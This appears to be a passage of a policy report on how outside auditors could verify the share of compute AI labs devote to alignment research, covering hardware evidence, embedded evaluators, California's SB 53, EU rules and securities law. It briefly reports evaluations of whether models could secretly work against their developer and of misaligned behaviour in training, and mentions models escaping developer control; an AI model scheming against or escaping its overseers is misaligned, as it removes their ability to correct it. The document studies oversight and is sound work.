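Physical evidence can't reliably distinguish research from serving customers either. A chip running a model for a lab's own researchers may look much like one running it for a customer. Data traffic could help, since customers are outside the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. An auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the fingerprint.

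The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that people can verify now or soon. This is reasonable for the amount of compute, but too optimistic for its allocation between safety and capability research.

### How physical evidence helps an auditor

Auditors can still use physical evidence to settle questions that company records leave unanswered. For example, power readings would help them tell whether machines were really idle during a gap in the log.

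Outside checks could also confirm that the code in the log is the code that ran. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes repeating declared jobs on separate computers and comparing the results with data captured from the original run. The company then couldn't run one program and show the auditor a different, harmless one. The auditor would still have to read the code and decide whether the job was alignment research.

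| Method | What it could show | Usable today? |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Chips at declared sites | Yes |
| Cloud billing records | Maximum chip-hours from each provider | Yes |
| Cloud usage data | Large training runs and inference | Probably, if the customer isn't disguising its work |
| Timing a chip's replies | Rough location | Not yet routine |
| Built-in chip counters | Activity and likely training | Yes, if the auditor trusts the company's readings |
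| Site power meter | Whether many chips are running | Yes |
| Detecting training from site power | Large, regular training runs | Only in simulation |
| Current probe on each chip | Work unlike the declaration | Only in small experiments |
| Repeating declared jobs | Whether the logged code ran | Still a proposal |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments could eventually combine six largely independent sources of evidence, three from chips and sensors and three from people. It cautions that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. An audit of a safety share could begin with inspections, bills and ordinary meters, and add the other sources as they improve.

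### Three inspections or seven

More physical evidence can also expose more secrets. War on the Rocks compares the problem with the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy, so each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

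Missile silos are relatively easy to check because they are large, stay in one place and have an obvious purpose. A data centre is just as visible, but it is hard to tell from outside what it is being used for. Fermenters pose the same problem, since one might make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and finding out which could expose a company's trade secrets.

Counting a lab's chips reveals relatively little about its work, but proving that they were used for safety research requires access to the lab's code and data. Even without that access, detailed power readings could show rivals when a lab starts a big training run, and a long series of reports could reveal the pace of its experiments. Better analysis might extract more from the same records years later.

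War on the Rocks argues that a monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and let the inspected party check what the inspectors collected and kept. A power meter could be set to report only whether a group of machines was idle at the times logged as idle. The company and the auditor would have to agree in advance how long to keep the detailed readings in case of a dispute, and who could see them.

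## Inspectors, law and the cost of a false report

No outside organisation appears to audit any AI company's safety share yet. The closest to this are embedded evaluators, researchers from other organisations who work inside a lab. Anthropic and OpenAI both made agreements with such evaluators in the autumn of 2026. Whether a company would face a penalty for publishing a false figure depends on laws that weren't written for compute shares.

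### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these in public without revealing the redacted material.

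Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will be able to publish without approval but will see less than METR does.

METR can probably find out how Anthropic divides its chips. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company can't share publicly, and presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative. Anthropic had already said in September that it wanted evaluators to monitor its compute measurements. But neither organisation has announced an audit of the 6 percent that Anthropic reported for safety work.

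An earlier METR project shows how little of this evidence might reach the public. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's data on training and compute and interviewed its staff between August 12 and October 29. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models almost twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in compute wasn't the reason. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

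Redactions would do less damage to a compute audit, because the main finding is a single percentage. Readers would still need to know what the company counted as safety work, so an auditor should have the right to publish the definition and the classifications that were hardest to decide along with the percentage.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would get employee-like access at OpenAI too. The agreements OpenAI announced on November 16 are much narrower.

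| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether the company would notice | Four months, and OpenAI pre-approves the employees it can freely talk to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing of results on internal-only models |
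| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

None of these assignments includes checking how OpenAI divides its compute. thezvi points out that none of them tests whether the company keeps its safety commitments in general, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

The assessors might not be able to get more compute for their work, either. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its full findings, including those the public can't see, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

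Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program* (2026). This would be a serious gap in a compute audit, because a job log records the chips a team used but not the requests that were refused. The evidence that OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of compute came from people who knew about the refusals. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

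Time is another constraint. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face hack had six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results often missed key details or were wrong. An auditor who had to classify thousands of research jobs would face a similar problem every quarter.

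### What the law requires

No law appears to require AI companies to use a stated percentage of their compute for alignment or safety. Two sets of rules come closer than most.

California's SB 53 is the first US law to regulate developers of frontier AI models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. The framework doesn't have to include a compute share. But the law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company that includes a share and doesn't comply with it can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

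SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk or whether it has followed its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The exception would probably protect a company whose reviewers honestly mislabelled some capability research as alignment research, but not one that knowingly counted a training run as alignment research. The law also protects certain safety employees who report violations, which could encourage someone who knew the real figure to come forward.

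SB 53 makes it risky for a company to secretly miss a promised share of compute, but the company can still drop the promise fairly easily by changing its framework. It doesn't need anyone's permission, though it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree that their management bodies will oversee whether the people responsible for managing severe risks have appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. The teams that test models must also have enough compute for long and repeated tests. But the code sets no percentage, and a company could meet both requirements while devoting very little compute to alignment research.

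The code is also vague about outside checks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that it calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators without specifying what that means in practice.

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Under the Act, the European Commission can demand information from the developers of these models. A company that gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $900 million. If the Commission asked how much compute a company's risk teams had, giving a false figure could cost the company far more than admitting to a low one.

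### False reports and broken promises

The law generally treats a false statement about the past more severely than a plan that didn't work out. The wording of a company's statement can therefore matter as much as the number in it.

| Statement | Likely position if it proves untrue |
|---|---|
| "Alignment is a priority for us" | Too vague for most legal claims |
| "We aim to use 10 percent for alignment next year" | Usually no liability, unless the company never intended to try |
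| "We will use 10 percent", in an SB 53 framework | A possible penalty, unless the company amends the framework first |
| "We used 10 percent last quarter" | Possible liability under SB 53, consumer law and securities law |

OpenAI's 2023 pledge falls between the second and third rows. It sounded firm but left so much undefined that a plaintiff would struggle to prove a breach before the four years were over. A quarterly report of the compute used would have given investigators a specific claim to test.

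California is already suing OpenAI for allegedly misleading the public about how safely it develops and tests models, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The claim relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and doesn't require proof that a company meant to deceive. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem every major lab has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The case concerns testing and monitoring, not compute shares, and no court has ruled yet, but a ruling could show how specific a safety claim has to be before a company is liable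 for it.

Fines under state law may be too small to deter false reports. Anthropic spent about $9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, so 1 percent of its compute for one quarter cost roughly $45 million. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is about 2 percent of that. In the OpenAI case, California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Courts can count many misleading communications as separate violations, so the total could be much larger, though hard for a company to predict.

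A false report could cost Anthropic more under securities law, since the company filed in 2026 to sell shares to the public. Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, forbids untrue or misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling shares, including shares in private companies. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company violates the rule only if it knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. Investors generally don't have to prove intent if the false statement is in the prospectus.

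These rules are hard to apply to a compute share. Shareholders who sue under Rule 10b-5 must show that the false statement cost them money, but a lab that secretly moved chips from alignment research to improving its products might have made them richer. They would have a better case if the share price fell when the truth came out, perhaps because customers left or regulators intervened. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, can bring a case without proving that investors lost money, but it must still show that the false figure was material.

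In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* that pure silence doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, although a half-truth can. A lab that publishes no safety share therefore takes less legal risk than one that publishes a wrong figure. That is a good reason to make reporting compulsory, with an exception like SB 53's for honest mistakes.

### A pledge that someone could enforce

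A public promise usually isn't a contract, because nobody gives the company anything in return. A company that wants to bind itself can make a contract with a particular organisation, such as an independent research fund. The fund could hire an auditor as its side of the bargain. A suitable pledge might read:

> In every quarter of 2027 and 2028, the Company will use at least 10 percent of its R&D compute for the alignment research defined in Annex A, which excludes monitoring and misuse safeguards. R&D compute is measured in H100-equivalent hours on all chips the Company owns or rents. Within 45 days of each quarter's end, an auditor chosen by both parties and paid by the Fund will check the Company's records and publish the share without the Company's approval. If the share falls short, the Company will give the Fund the missing percentage points of its R&D compute during the next quarter,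 and the Fund may sue for them.

The annex would also have to define R&D compute and set the chip conversion rates. Unlike an SB 53 framework, the contract would stay in force until both sides agreed to change it. The company could put the same promise in its framework so that the state could penalise a breach.

The third sentence gives the fund a definite claim. Without it, the fund would have to prove how much money it lost because a company did too little research, which might be impossible. Suppose the company uses 100 million hours of R&D compute in one quarter and only 8 percent goes to alignment, so it owes the fund 2 percentage points. If its compute doubles every six months, it will use about 141 million hours in the next quarter, and the fund will receive 2.8 million hours instead of the 2 million that were missing. Measuring the debt in percentage points keeps the company from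 gaining by waiting until it has more compute.

The fund and the company should choose the auditor together, because the fund receives compute whenever the auditor finds a shortfall. The contract would also need an arbitrator for disputed classifications. If each of the four yearly audits used as many AI tokens as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, the tokens would cost $1.6 million a year. The fund would also have to pay for staff, and it shouldn't rely on the audited company for the money.

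The donated chips wouldn't come with access to the company's unreleased models, so the remedy is a poor substitute for doing the research. The company might prefer to donate chips rather than give its own alignment team more influence. The fund could ask for model access too, but few labs would agree before they had missed a target.

### Auditors who depend on the company

Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it chose as its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business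 with the labs they assess.

Listed companies also pay their financial auditors, so payment alone doesn't make an audit worthless. But financial auditors work under professional standards, and regulators can punish them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

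An auditor that refuses payment from a company can still depend on it in other ways. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI supplies the compute and approves the staff. A law could give auditors the right to enter labs and fund their work through a levy on the large ones. Until such a law exists, a contract that the company can't cancel on its own offers some protection.

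### Disclosure that helps rivals

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the company's redactions of METR's report. He argued that publishing what drives Anthropic's progress would show others how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

His argument is strong for training methods but weak for a quarterly safety share. Knowing that a rival used 10 percent of its research compute for alignment doesn't help anyone train a better model, and Anthropic has already published such a figure for one week. A share published every two weeks could reveal more, because a sudden fall might mean that a large training run had begun. The auditor could therefore check the records every two weeks but publish only the quarterly figure and a warning if the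 alignment team had lost most of its compute for part of the quarter.

Companies also worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that labs and evaluators have discussed stopping people embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This is sensible for individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, each lab would need a different auditor, and two auditors might classify the same kind of research differently. One organisation could avoid this by sending a separate team to each lab. The teams would use the same definitions and share decisions about hard cases with the company details removed.

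### Rules that protect the biggest labs

Audit costs weigh most heavily on small labs, so a legal requirement could use a revenue threshold like SB 53's.

A fixed percentage can also favour the leading labs. Cutting capability research from 60 to 55 percent of total compute delays a lab by about three weeks if its compute doubles every six months, but by about six and a half weeks if it doubles once a year. A smaller lab that can't buy chips as quickly would therefore fall further behind under the same rule.

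Exempting smaller labs would fix this, but it could leave out a company that trains a dangerous model with relatively little money. A minimum share that rises with a lab's total compute would be a reasonable compromise. The largest developers would have to reserve 10 percent, smaller ones would start at, say, 3 percent, and every lab would still have to report its share accurately.
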